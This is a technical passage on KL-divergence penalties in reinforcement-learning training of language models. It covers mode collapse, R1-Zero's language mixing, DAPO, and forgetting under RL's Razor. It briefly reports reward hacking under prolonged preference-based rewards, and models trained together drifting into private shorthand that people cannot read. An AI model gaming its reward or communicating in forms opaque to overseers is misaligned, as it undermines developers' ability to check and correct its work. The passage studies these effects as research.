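Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to the model concentrating on a single way of solving each problem. They proved that a fixed penalty cannot prevent this if the gap between the rewards of the best and next-best strategies is large enough relative to β. Suppose the reference model uses two strategies equally often, and one earns 0.01 more on average. The better strategy's share at the optimum is 1/(1 + exp(−0.01/β)), which is 52.5% at β = 0.1, 73% at β = 0.01 and 99.995% at β = 0.001.

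A stronger penalty can postpone the failure. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), raising β to 0.04 delayed the collapse of GRPO training, but the model was substantially less accurate than one trained with the paper's own method, which varies the prompts.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that without a penalty, GRPO's errors increased over time in training from scratch with rare rewards. But this penalty pulled the model toward the version that had just written the current batch of answers, which kept repeated updates on that batch from going too far. It did not preserve an original model's behavior, because training from scratch has no original model.

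Some researchers want to keep the reference model but use it differently. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the usual penalty makes a model copy the reference model's mistakes along with its good answers, which can work against the reward. It proposes preserving the set of answers to which the reference model assigns high probability, but not their exact probabilities.

Huang and colleagues' method, Mesh Learning, suggests four approaches to each problem and measures how much more likely each has become than under the original model. It penalizes uneven growth but lets all four become more likely together. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, scored 56.7% on the 2026 AIME with Mesh Learning, compared with 43.3% with GRPO. Suggesting the approaches without the penalty brought no improvement.

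### Reasoning that is hard for people to read

R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek attributed the mixing to the model's multilingual pretraining and saw it most when the training questions came in several languages. The reward covered only the final answer and the required format, so it didn't penalize switching languages.

R1-Zero's language mixing shows that a weak KL penalty with a moving reference is not enough to keep reasoning readable. It does not show what happens without a penalty, because R1-Zero had one. Suppose the reference model writes a mixed-language solution 10,000 times less often than one in a single language. At β = 0.001, the mixed version becomes more likely than the other if it raises the expected reward by more than 0.001 × ln 10,000, or about 0.009. At β = 0.1, the gain would have to exceed about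 0.92. Once mixing is common, the next replacement of the reference model reduces the penalty on it further.

For R1, DeepSeek targeted the problem directly. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, and a language model used these as examples to rewrite more, which people then checked. R1 learned from thousands of these examples before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also added a language-consistency reward:

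(words in the target language) / (all words in the reasoning)

A solution with 10% of its words in another language therefore loses 0.1. If a correct answer is worth 1, mixing in those words would still raise the expected reward whenever it increased the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points.

DeepSeek measured the effect of the language-consistency reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, the model's reasoning became steadily less consistent in language. Adding it kept consistency stable, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. The effect on scores could be different for a model as large as R1. DeepSeek accepted the drop because people prefer readable text, but noted that R1-Zero's raw reasoning might have potential that human habits would limit.

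DAPO addressed a different readability problem. Very long answers often contained gibberish and repeated words, and GRPO's averaging gave each token in a long answer too little weight to discourage this. DAPO weighted every token equally, which made the growth in answer length healthier. Like DeepSeek, it solved the problem without a stronger KL penalty.

R1-Zero's mixed languages resemble DORA's private conventions in that both developed because they suited the agent's training, regardless of what people would expect. But DORA's conventions depended on how its partners responded, whereas only R1-Zero used its reasoning text, as a basis for what it wrote next. Unreadable reasoning makes the model's work harder to check, but the final answer can still be correct, and a person can use it without reading the rest.

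### When another model reads the text

Language models are more comparable to DORA when they train by talking to each other, because their reward then depends on what a partner understands. Lewis and colleagues' negotiation bots drifted away from English when trained this way.

Those bots had learned their English from a few thousand short negotiations. A modern model knows English far better, so it might drift more slowly, but two copies rewarded only for results still have no reason to prefer ordinary English to a shorthand they both understand. A penalty weight of 0.001 would do little to stop them, especially if the reference model is also updated during training. A fixed reference model, or a partner that does not learn, would help words keep their usual meanings. It is unclear how strong this constraint would have to be for current models.

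Researchers also use "self-play" for training in which a model writes new practice problems for itself. Huang and colleagues cite a 2026 project of this kind by Liang and colleagues. When a model sets and solves its own problems, no one else has to understand its output, so the risk of a private language is smaller.

### Staying close without a penalty

Reinforcement learning may keep a model fairly close to its starting point even without a penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate a fixed set of example answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. Their reinforcement learning used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty.

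Researchers trained dozens of models with different settings, then tested them on the new task and on unrelated older ones. Models trained with reinforcement learning improved on the new task while scoring almost the same on the older ones. Supervised fine-tuning made models lose earlier skills, and in mathematics even small gains on the new task came with a sharp drop on the older ones.

Lambert cites this study for the link between KL divergence and forgetting. The figure of 96% of the variation comes from a small image classifier trained to tell odd digits from even ones. For the language models it was 71%, which is still a strong relationship.

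Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it makes successful answers the model already writes more likely, while supervised fine-tuning can pull the model toward examples it would almost never have produced. Two further tests support this. In the digit task, supervised training on the correct labels closest to the original model's behavior caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning also caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning itself. The amount of forgetting therefore depends on how far training moves the model, not on which method is used.

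How far a model has to move depends on how well it could already do the task. If the starting model succeeds with probability s, the closest policy that always succeeds is the starting model without its wrong answers. Its KL(π‖π_ref) is ln(1/s):

| Starting model succeeds | Smallest possible divergence |
|---|---|
| Half the time | 0.7 |
| 1% of the time | 4.6 |
| Once in a million | 13.8 |

A model can thus stay close to its starting point while learning a task it can already partly do, but must change more to learn a solution it was very unlikely to produce. This helps reconcile *RL's Razor* with the expectation in the DeepSeek and DAPO papers that reasoning models will diverge a lot from their starting points. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model that already followed instructions, while R1-Zero and DAPO started from pretrained models that solved few competition problems, and R1-Zero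 was trained for thousands of steps.

Li and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with *RL's Razor*. Training on database queries without a penalty lowered their model's average score in mathematics, an earlier skill, from 60.4% to 52.4%. One possible reason for the difference is that they counted success over many attempts. A model that keeps its usual way of solving a problem can still do well on tests that allow one answer, even if it has lost the alternatives that would have helped on later attempts.

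The usual KL penalty made that loss worse, with an average of 48.5%. It applied only to the training questions, so it did not directly protect the model's behavior on mathematics. To preserve a particular skill, a developer may do better to include examples of it in training, or at least test for it, than to rely on a general penalty. DeepSeek limited how long it trained R1 on preference-based rewards, which come from a fallible model. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because longer training on them led to reward hacking.
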